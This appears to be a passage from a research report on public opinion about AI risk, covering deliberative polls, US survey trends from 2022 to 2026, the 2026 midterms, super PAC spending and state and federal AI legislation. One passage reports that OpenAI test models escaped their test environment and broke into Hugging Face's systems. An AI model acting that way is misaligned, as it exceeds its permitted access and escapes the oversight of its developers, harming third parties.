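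Most of the evidence on behaviour is what people said they would do. Hoes and Gilardi gave some participants the chance to sign a petition, but their article reports effects only on beliefs. Most participants in these studies were also paid for their attention, and Hou and colleagues excluded anyone who failed a reading test. If a message raised concern by six points among its readers, but only one voter in twenty read it, average concern among all voters would rise by 0.3 points.

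## Citizens' panels and deliberative polls

Most tests of messages about AI risk gave people a few minutes with a one-sided text. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample, give participants balanced briefings, let them discuss the subject in groups and question experts, then survey them again. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s, and Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* reports more than 150 such polls in 50 countries. In a large American poll, many participants changed their views over a weekend, but most of the change had gone within a year. Deliberative polls on AI have mainly covered the design of chatbots and similar products, so we can infer little from them about what people would conclude about extinction.

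### America in One Room

In September 2019, 526 registered voters from around the United States spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes the event, called America in One Room. NORC recruited the voters from a panel it had drawn at random from the population. It also recruited a control group of 844, who answered the same questions but did not receive a briefing or take part in the discussions.

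Before seeing any materials, participants rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). They then received arguments, checked by experts with opposing views, for and against each proposal. In Dallas, the organisers randomly assigned participants to groups of about 13, with moderators trained to hide their opinions. Each group discussed an issue for 90 minutes and agreed on questions, which a panel of experts with opposing views then answered. At the end, participants rated the proposals again in a confidential questionnaire. The groups never voted, which reduced the pressure to go along with the majority. Citizens' assemblies and citizens' juries, by contrast, usually try to agree on joint recommendations.

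Fishkin and colleagues concentrated on the 26 proposals that divided the parties most. The table gives average ratings for seven of them.

| Proposal | Republicans, before and after | Democrats, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 7.1 → 4.7 | 3.3 → 2.4 |
| Keep protecting immigrants who arrived illegally as children | 4.6 → 6.1 | 8.7 → 9.3 |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 7.5 → 5.7 | 1.9 → 1.8 |
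| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 4.2 → 6.2 | 7.2 → 8.6 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | 3.3 → 2.6 | 8.3 → 6.3 |
| Give every newborn a government bond | 2.7 → 1.4 | 6.8 → 3.5 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 3.5 → 3.0 | 8.1 → 7.9 |

The parties ended closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals, while the control group hardly changed. Republicans moved most on immigration, where the share who wanted undocumented immigrants to go home before applying to return fell from 79% to 40%. Democrats moved most on expensive economic programmes, and their support for the newborn bond fell from 62% to 21%. Each party also rated the other 13 or 14 points more warmly on a 100-point scale.

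These results partly support Coppock's claim that information moves everyone in the same direction. The two parties' averages moved the same way on 19 of the 26 proposals, and on the other seven at least one party's change was small enough to be due to chance. But the changes often differed greatly in size, whereas Coppock expects them to be similar.

Fishkin and colleagues think the parties converged because partisans had heard mostly one side, and because having to give reasons to people who disagreed made them care more about accuracy. If so, deliberation should change opinions less when people have not already taken sides. The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 proposals that divided them less.

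The researchers also argue that a briefing without discussion would not have been enough. They cite earlier deliberative polls in which people who only received information changed little, which is reasonable evidence. They add that information alone is likely to backfire among partisans, but the correction trials described earlier found that this rarely happens.

### A year later

In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues surveyed the participants and the control group again. They combined the 26 ratings into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, participants' average score fell from 4.3 to 3.2 over the weekend, then rose back to 4.0 within ten months. On the economy, it rose from 4.3 to 4.8, then returned to 4.3. The long-term effect on policy views, measured relative to the control group, seemed to disappear.

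Participants had gone back to their usual friends and news sources during a bitter election campaign, much as a pupil might return from a biology class to a creationist congregation.

The effect on voting seemed to last much longer. In October 2020, 59.5% of participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3% for Donald Trump, a gap of 28 points, compared with 4 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to a "civic awakening", in which participants followed the campaign more closely, learned more about politics and gained confidence in their own opinions.

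However, the two groups already differed before the weekend. The participants' average policy score was about 0.33 points more liberal than the control group's, while the weekend moved them only 0.27 points in that direction. The share of Democrats was also about 3 percentage points higher among participants, and the share of Republicans about 5 percentage points lower. If everyone had voted with their party, these party differences would account for about 8 points of the 24-point difference between the gaps.

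The researchers still found unexpectedly high support for Biden among participants with middling policy views after adjusting for earlier party loyalty and opinions of the candidates. But changes in policy views over the weekend explained an increase of only about two percentage points in the likelihood of voting for him. The other parts of the civic awakening helped explain who intended to vote, but not which candidate they intended to vote for. Most of the difference in candidate choice therefore has no clear explanation, which makes it weak evidence that a weekend of discussion can change votes a year later.

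### Company forums on AI

Meta, the owner of Facebook, sponsored an online deliberative poll on AI chatbots in October 2023. The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that began as a British government unit, designed and ran it with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs. In *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) report that 1,545 people took part in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, with another 1,108 in control groups. Meta chose the countries, and an advisory committee checked the briefing. The proposals covered questions such as whether chatbots should seem human, cause offence or take part in romantic relationships, but none dealt with catastrophe or loss of control.

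Participants became slightly more positive about AI. The share who thought it had a positive impact rose from 50% to 54% in the United States and from 66% to 75% in Spain. It also rose in Brazil and Germany, but by less than in Spain. These figures don't subtract any change in the control groups. Some participants may also have become more positive because they tried AI, since the share of Americans in the forum who had used a chatbot rose from 60% to 71%.

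Chang and colleagues used the control groups to measure changes in opinion on the proposals, and most changes were small. In the United States, only four of about 38 changes were statistically significant, and chance would produce about two. The largest was a drop of 0.6 points out of 10 in support for letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user. Spain had eleven significant changes, too many to attribute to chance. The contrast with America in One Room fits Fishkin's explanation, because few people had already taken sides on how a chatbot should behave.

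Chang and colleagues' claim that their results apply to each country's general population is doubtful. YouGov interviewed 16,344 members of its opt-in panels, of whom 5,476 were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of these, and 1,545 came. About 60% of the American participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, whereas Pew found in July 2023 that 18% of American adults had used ChatGPT. Weighting by age, sex and education would not fully correct for this difference.

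Meta and Stanford held another forum in October 2024, on AI agents. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* reports that about 1,000 people took part in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Participants supported agents that remember earlier conversations and respond to emotional cues, especially if users could see and control what the agents were doing. Meta promised to publish more about how it used the results.

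In November 2025, six companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, joined a similar forum with 503 people in the United States and India. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, academics and nonprofit groups checked the briefing. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial decisions, but became more open to this if users had to approve an action before the agent completed it. The guiding questions were how people should use agents and where they see the most value in them, according to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*. Those questions presuppose that companies will build agents, so the forum could not show whether the public would rather they stopped.

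### Panels on AI policy

Other panels have discussed what governments should do. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a deliberative poll on Colorado's AI law that the lab organised in October 2025. It involved 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The participants discussed algorithms that help make decisions about jobs, housing and health care, not generative AI. The Colorado groups were so small that, if half of each group supported a proposal, the difference between them would have a margin of error of about 18 points.

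The Belgian government convened a citizens' panel in early 2024, during Belgium's presidency of the Council of the European Union. Sixty randomly selected people met over three weekends to consider AI's role in the EU, then delivered joint recommendations. Their subject was AI in general rather than human extinction. Joint recommendations can show what a group agrees on, but not how many members changed their minds.

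Britain's People's Panel on AI came closer to the subject of catastrophic risk. In November 2023, the campaign group Connected by Data, with support from charities and research institutes, brought together 11 members of the public to attend events held alongside the government's AI Safety Summit, which was about the dangers of the most advanced models. The panel's recommendations included a global body to govern AI. The panel was far too small to represent national opinion, and it had no control group, so nobody can tell whether the events changed its members' views. Connected by Data is now the interim secretariat of Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to make citizens' deliberation central to international AI governance.

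### Letting an AI agent take part

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had 746 Americans divide an imaginary budget for AI safety among four priorities, such as limits on government surveillance and consent for the use of personal data. Each person tried three methods in random order, each on a different topic. In one, the person joined a discussion with four AI agents playing other members of the public. In another, an AI agent interviewed the person and then took part in the discussion on their behalf. In the third, a single AI system interviewed the person and wrote a policy by itself.

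People's own budgets changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points after they joined a discussion and 13.9 points after an agent represented them. No group filled in the budget twice without a discussion or an agent in between, so some of this change may be noise, as in the AI Impacts survey. The reliable finding is the 1.5-point difference, which suggests that taking part directly changes opinions slightly more. The other participants were all AI agents, so the study cannot show how talking to other people would compare.

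The agents would also give some people more influence than others. In separate tests with simulated people, an agent had more effect on the final policy if it was instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative. A campaign group could exploit this by telling its supporters how to instruct their agents.

### Objections and replies

Very few people take part in deliberative events. Reaching even 1% of America's roughly 170 million registered voters would require more than 3,000 events the size of America in One Room. Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman once proposed a "Deliberation Day", on which the whole country would meet in small groups before a national election. A cheaper option is to hold discussions online with automated moderators, and *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* investigates whether these can produce some of the same effects as meeting in person. Turnout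 is an obstacle as well as cost. Meta's 2023 forum was online, and only 39% of the people who had expressed interest and received an invitation took part.

Critics can also argue that whoever writes the briefing determines the result. Fishkin and colleagues can reply that Dallas participants moved left on immigration and right on the economy, and that a consistently biased briefing would be unlikely to do this. More than 90% of participants also strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. These are good answers to doubts about how organisers handle an agreed list of proposals, but they don't address who chooses the list. A company that pays for a forum on its products has little reason to ask whether anyone should build much more powerful systems.

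Balance would be especially hard to achieve on extinction, because how organisers presented expert opinion could affect the result. If they invited one expert who expected catastrophe and one who dismissed it, participants might think that researchers were evenly split. If they gave the median researcher's estimate of 5%, that figure might reassure people who had assumed a higher one, as it may have done in the AI Impacts survey.

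Even a well-run panel may have no effect on people who weren't there. The political scientist Welp (2026) argues in *Why citizens’ assemblies can’t tackle populism* that such panels cannot restore trust or stop populism. Fishkin and colleagues reply that the main purpose is to advise decision-makers on what an informed public would want, so it matters little if participants' views later change back. Such advice can reach politicians without changing mass opinion. Two members of Congress attended a December 2025 meeting on public attitudes to AI that the Hoover Institution held with Stanford's lab.

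### What campaigners can learn

A deliberative poll estimates what people would think if they had time, balanced information and a reason to listen to each other. A campaign cannot provide those conditions for a whole country, so a large change of opinion in a deliberative poll does not show how far a campaign could move the public. The reversal after Dallas suggests that even people who had changed their minds would need reminding.

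Campaigners could still use deliberative polls to find out whether their support survives opposing arguments. A poll on pausing AI development would use a random sample, unlike the self-selected audience at Soares's Harvard talk, and participants would hear equally from researchers who want a pause and researchers who think it would be a mistake. If support rose, politicians would have some reason to expect it to survive a public debate. If it fell, the majorities in ordinary polls would probably be vulnerable to a well-funded opposing campaign.

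The Cosmos Institute suggests that deliberative polls could also be used to judge persuasion by AI systems, whose influence on a person's views should resemble the effect of taking part in such a poll on the same subject. A chatbot that moved people much further than balanced discussion did, or in a different direction, would fail this test even if everything it told them was true.

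## How opinion about AI moved from 2022 to 2026

Experiments and deliberative polls involve too few people to explain changes in national opinion. Repeated surveys can show when opinion changed, but it is much harder to tell which events caused the changes. Americans became much more concerned about AI between late 2022 and the summer of 2023. Overall concern has risen little since, but the share who see AI as a possible cause of human extinction has kept growing. In the elections of November 2026, voters clearly rejected local data centres, but few named AI as their most important issue.

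### The main trends

Pew has asked people since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. McClain and Park give the results up to June 2026. The longest series on extinction is in the Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. The Observatory asks 300 people from an opt-in panel to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years, and counts how many of them mention AI, robots or computers.

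| Survey date | Events since the previous row | Mainly concerned (Pew) | Name AI as an extinction risk (Observatory) |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | | 37% | No survey |
| December 2022 | Release of ChatGPT | 38% | 7% |
| April 2023 | Open letter calling for a six-month pause | No survey | 12% |
| Summer 2023 | Statement on extinction risk by AI company heads and researchers | 52% | No survey |
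| April 2024 | | No survey | 15% |
| August 2024 | | 51% | No survey |
| June 2025 | | 50% | No survey |
| December 2025 | Publication of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | No survey | 24% |
| June 2026 | | 52% | No survey |
| Summer 2026 | OpenAI models break into another company's systems | No survey | 34% |

Concern in Pew's surveys rose 14 points between December 2022 and summer 2023. The rise was similar in every age group, from 13 points among adults under 30 to 16 among those 50 and over. This fits Coppock's claim that different groups respond to new information in much the same way.

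Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 but fell from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64. These changes roughly cancelled out, so the national figure stayed flat. The share of young adults who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs also rose, from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, and Gallup (2026) found a rise from 62% to 75% in a single year. Worry about jobs may therefore explain much of the increase in young people's concern, though the polls cannot prove it.

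The Observatory's samples are small, so each figure could be off by about five points. The ten-point rise in the latest survey is probably real, since it exceeds the margin of error of about seven points for that change. The Observatory thinks awareness is growing faster than before, but the apparent acceleration could easily be chance.

Polls repeated within 2026 mostly show little change in general attitudes. In the two Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys, the share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country was 42% in spring and 39% in summer, a difference well within the margin of error. Over the same months, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%. In Quinnipiac University polls, 55% of Americans in March and 53% in September expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, while 34% expected more good both times.

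Park reports that in Pew's October survey, more people than before expected AI to harm the environment and school education, and that young adults drove the increase. This does not contradict Quinnipiac's result, because people can become more worried about these harms without changing their overall view of AI.

### What the events can explain

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Pew ran its 2022 survey about two weeks later, when few people had used the chatbot, and found almost the same level of concern as in 2021. By the next survey, millions of people had tried chatbots, OpenAI had released the more capable GPT-4, and prominent researchers had signed both open letters. Because these events all happened between two surveys, nobody can tell from Pew's figures how much each contributed to the 14-point rise in concern.

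The book by Yudkowsky and Soares came out in September 2025. Even if it had sold 500,000 copies in the United States and convinced every reader, it would have changed the minds of only about 0.2% of American adults. It could have had a larger effect through interviews and news coverage. Pew found that concern rose only two points between June 2025 and June 2026, and many other events that year may have contributed to the rise.

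In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that observers saw this as the first real case of AI escaping human control outside a laboratory exercise. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, argues that OpenAI had failed to restrict the models properly and that talk of "rogue" AI repeats the industry's boasts about its products. Both accounts can be partly right, since a poor barrier can let a model do something its makers did not intend. But they suggest different lessons for the public, about the danger of powerful models or about careless companies.

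The warnings continued in September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that AI could cause human extinction. AI company leaders also called for slower development. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a poll in which 60% of the electorate thought AI executives were "telling the truth about real dangers", so most people did not share Ben's earlier suspicion that such warnings are hype. Yet about three-quarters of respondents in Quinnipiac's September poll had little or no trust in these leaders, which suggests that some people believe AI companies' warnings about their own products despite distrusting the companies.

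The summer's events may not explain all of the rise in the Observatory's figure from 24% to 34%. The figure had already been rising by about 0.45 points a month between April 2024 and December 2025, and at that pace it would have gained roughly four points by late summer without any incident. The other six points are within the margin of error, and may also reflect news about AI's growing abilities in the first half of 2026. The Observatory tentatively attributes the rise to both faster progress in AI and the summer's rogue models.

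To measure the effect of an event, researchers need to estimate what people would have thought without it. A survey already under way when news breaks can help, because the people interviewed just before and just after may be similar. But Annenberg finished its summer interviews on 19 July, two days before OpenAI's disclosure. If it questions the same people again, it can at least measure how many changed their minds, though it would have no group that missed the news to compare them with.

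Different fears about AI can also move in different directions. YouGov found that concern about AI ending the human race rose after March 2025, while the share of people who expected AI to reduce jobs in their own industry fell. A single event that made people dislike AI probably would not have caused both changes.

### Why awareness can rise while attitudes stay flat

Someone who disliked AI in 2023 because it threatened her job may since have heard that it could also cause extinction. She would now name AI in the Observatory's survey, but she would give Pew the same answer because she was already more concerned than excited. Pew's question doesn't measure whether she has become more worried or found a new reason to worry.

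Suppose 52 of 100 people are mainly concerned about AI in both years. In the first year, 12 of the 100 name AI as an extinction risk, and in the second year 34 do. If everyone who newly names it was already concerned, the number naming it nearly triples while the general attitude does not change.

The Observatory's question also allows only three answers. A person who listed a pandemic, nuclear war and climate change in 2022 might replace the pandemic with AI in 2026 because COVID-19 has faded from the news, without thinking AI any more likely to cause extinction than before. The question is therefore closer to a measure of salience than of belief, though thinking of AI as a danger is still far from basing a vote on it.

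Attitudes can also stay flat overall because opposing influences cancel out. As more people use chatbots, some will find them helpful and become less worried, while others will hear about an escaped model and become more worried. A flat national figure therefore does not prove that the warnings had no effect.

### The parties change places

Republicans used to be more concerned about AI than Democrats. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) found that this gap had disappeared by June 2025, when 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were mainly concerned. By June 2026, Democrats were more concerned, by 56% to 49%, according to figures that Pew published that September and Roser cites. The new gap therefore opened before the Hugging Face incident, and nearly all of it came from Democrats becoming more concerned.

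Elite cues could explain this. President Trump returned to office in January 2025, and his administration promoted AI and reduced federal oversight of it. In Zaller's model, attentive Republicans would hear more praise of AI from leaders they trust, and attentive Democrats would have a new reason to distrust it. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the parties viewed AI companies about equally in 2024, but Democrats had almost no favourable view of them by 2026. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found a similar reversal in confidence that the government can regulate AI effectively, though this may have more to do with who runs the government than with AI.

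Some evidence does not fit this explanation. Republicans who simply followed their president should have become more favourable to AI. But between Annenberg's spring and summer surveys, opposition to local data centres rose from 39% to 54% among Republicans, slightly more than the rise from 57% to 69% among Democrats. Republicans may have cared more about their electricity bills or the land near their homes. Gallup also found that Republicans' trust in AI fell from 41% to 35% in a year, the largest drop of any political group.

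Age explains little of the growth in the party gap. Young adults lean Democratic, and concern among them rose by eight points between 2025 and 2026. If they made up 25% of Democrats and 16% of Republicans, this rise would add 2 points to concern among Democrats and 1.3 points among Republicans. That would widen the gap by less than one point, but it widened by about six.

In mid-September, Trump wrote that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. Hashim and colleagues cite a poll published that week in which 17% of Trump voters and the same share of Harris voters thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity. A few days later, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious.

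These polls do not show that Trump's statement divided the parties, because they asked different questions. Voters of both parties may be equally likely to hold the most extreme view but differ on whether AI's overall risks are serious. Researchers could test the statement's effect by showing it to a random half of a sample of Republicans. Until someone does, cues from political leaders plausibly explain part of the new gap, but they have not overridden Republicans' own worries.

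### Did opinion turn into votes?

Democrats won large majorities in both houses of Congress in the US midterm elections of November 2026. In a New York Times/Siena poll, fewer than 0.5% of respondents named AI or data centres as the issue most important to their vote, while 22% named the economy (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Was this the AI election?*). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% called AI the country's most important problem.

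The summer's events do not seem to have much changed the share of people who consider AI the top issue. In The Argument's poll, which Jain reported in June, 6% listed AI among their top two issues. If half of them ranked it first, that would match the 3% that Reuters/Ipsos found in October, though the two pollsters asked different questions.

An NBC exit poll cited in *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) gave a very different impression, with 56% of voters saying that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. The New York Times/Siena poll let people name any issue, whereas NBC asked about AI directly and did not make voters choose between it and the economy. Voters could also have been thinking of a candidate's position on a local data centre. The 56% is therefore better evidence that many people cared about the subject than that it decided their vote.

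Campaigns still treated AI as a useful issue. According to Hashim and colleagues, the House Democrats' campaign committee mentioned AI or data centres in its public messaging advice to allied groups in almost half of the key contested races. Technology and AI ranked sixth among Democratic advertising topics by spending. One advertisement in Montana featured the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warning of human extinction, but the committee's attacks focused on tax breaks for data centres.

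A small group of committed voters can matter even if most people rank an issue low. Brad Carson, who leads the pro-safety campaign group Public First, argues that politics is about bringing such voters together. He has an interest in saying so, but Hashim and colleagues point out that people who vote solely on gun safety or abortion can swing elections, even though neither has ever been among most voters' top five issues. British opponents of GM crops also succeeded as a committed minority. To test the claim, researchers would need to know how many people would switch parties over AI, which most polls don't measure.

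Analysts disagree about how much AI affected the result. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories partly to growing anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concludes that AI decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures. Pre-election polls support Hashim. The Information could still be partly right if AI made voters more anxious about jobs and electricity bills, because they would have described these to pollsters as worries about the economy.

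The clearest votes on AI were about data centres, the buildings that house the computers it runs on. Gage reports that voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in ten states. Organisers may have proposed these measures mainly where they expected to win, but the result fits Annenberg's summer survey, in which 61% opposed a local data centre and 14% supported one. The ballots asked about the issue directly, so voters did not have to rank it above the economy. But people can vote against a data centre because of its noise without having any view on transformative AI.

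### Money on both sides

Campaigners had feared that AI companies would outspend them. Leading the Future, an industry-backed super PAC that promoted AI's economic benefits, started with more than $100 million. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited money but may not coordinate with candidates. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) says that by October Leading the Future had reported a quarter without new donations. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes industry groups changing their tactics because of a backlash in both parties.

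According to Gage, industry-aligned super PACs spent $27.9 million up to 6 November, and groups that favoured safety rules or wanted to curb the industry's power spent $44.4 million. Industry money went to both sides, since Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit.

The industry's side lost all three competitive general-election races that Gage lists for Leading the Future's network, including the Senate race in South Carolina, which Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, calls its largest bet. Two groups hostile to the industry targeted ten candidates between them, and all ten lost (11 if Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, whom both groups targeted, is counted twice). But nine of the ten were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats.

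If each of those nine Republicans had an 80% chance of losing without any spending on AI, and the races were independent, all nine would lose about 13% of the time. A national swing affects many races at once, so the chance would be higher. The groups' perfect record is therefore weak evidence that their advertisements worked.

The candidates' party predicted the results better than their position on AI did. Public First's network backed candidates from both parties, and its Democrats won while most of its Republicans lost. In Florida's 25th district, the Democrat backed by the industry's network beat the Republican backed by Public First's. This is consistent with Kalla and Broockman's trials, in which campaigning just before a general election rarely changed votes.

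Win rates can also mislead because a fund can choose to back safe candidates. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Even so, a poor record may matter if it makes legislators less afraid of the AI industry's money.

### From votes to law

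Public concern had produced little federal law before the election, and Congress had not passed a law regulating superintelligent AI. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a late-September poll in which 58% of registered voters opposed companies building such systems.

State laws did not follow public opinion closely either. California and New York require large AI companies to report critical safety incidents, but only those that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face incident fell below that threshold. Booth reports that Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law, said publicly that the legislature's original version would have covered the incident and that lobbying by OpenAI and others had weakened it. This supports Trippenbach and colleagues' view that organised interests shape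 policy when voters give an issue low priority.

Politicians became more active in the autumn. The White House created a "Super Intelligence Force" to assess AI risks, and Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of a powerful House committee, supported a way to shut down models that escape control, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). In November, California proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors for AI companies. A revised federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, added the risk of AI systems improving themselves, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). These politicians may have been responding to voters, but they had also seen the summer's incident and heard the companies' warnings.

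Hashim expects Congress to pass a stronger bill than the FRONTIER Act early in 2027, though Trump would still have to sign it. If that happens, public concern about AI may have helped persuade the new majority to act, but the voters who elected that majority would mostly have had other issues in mind.
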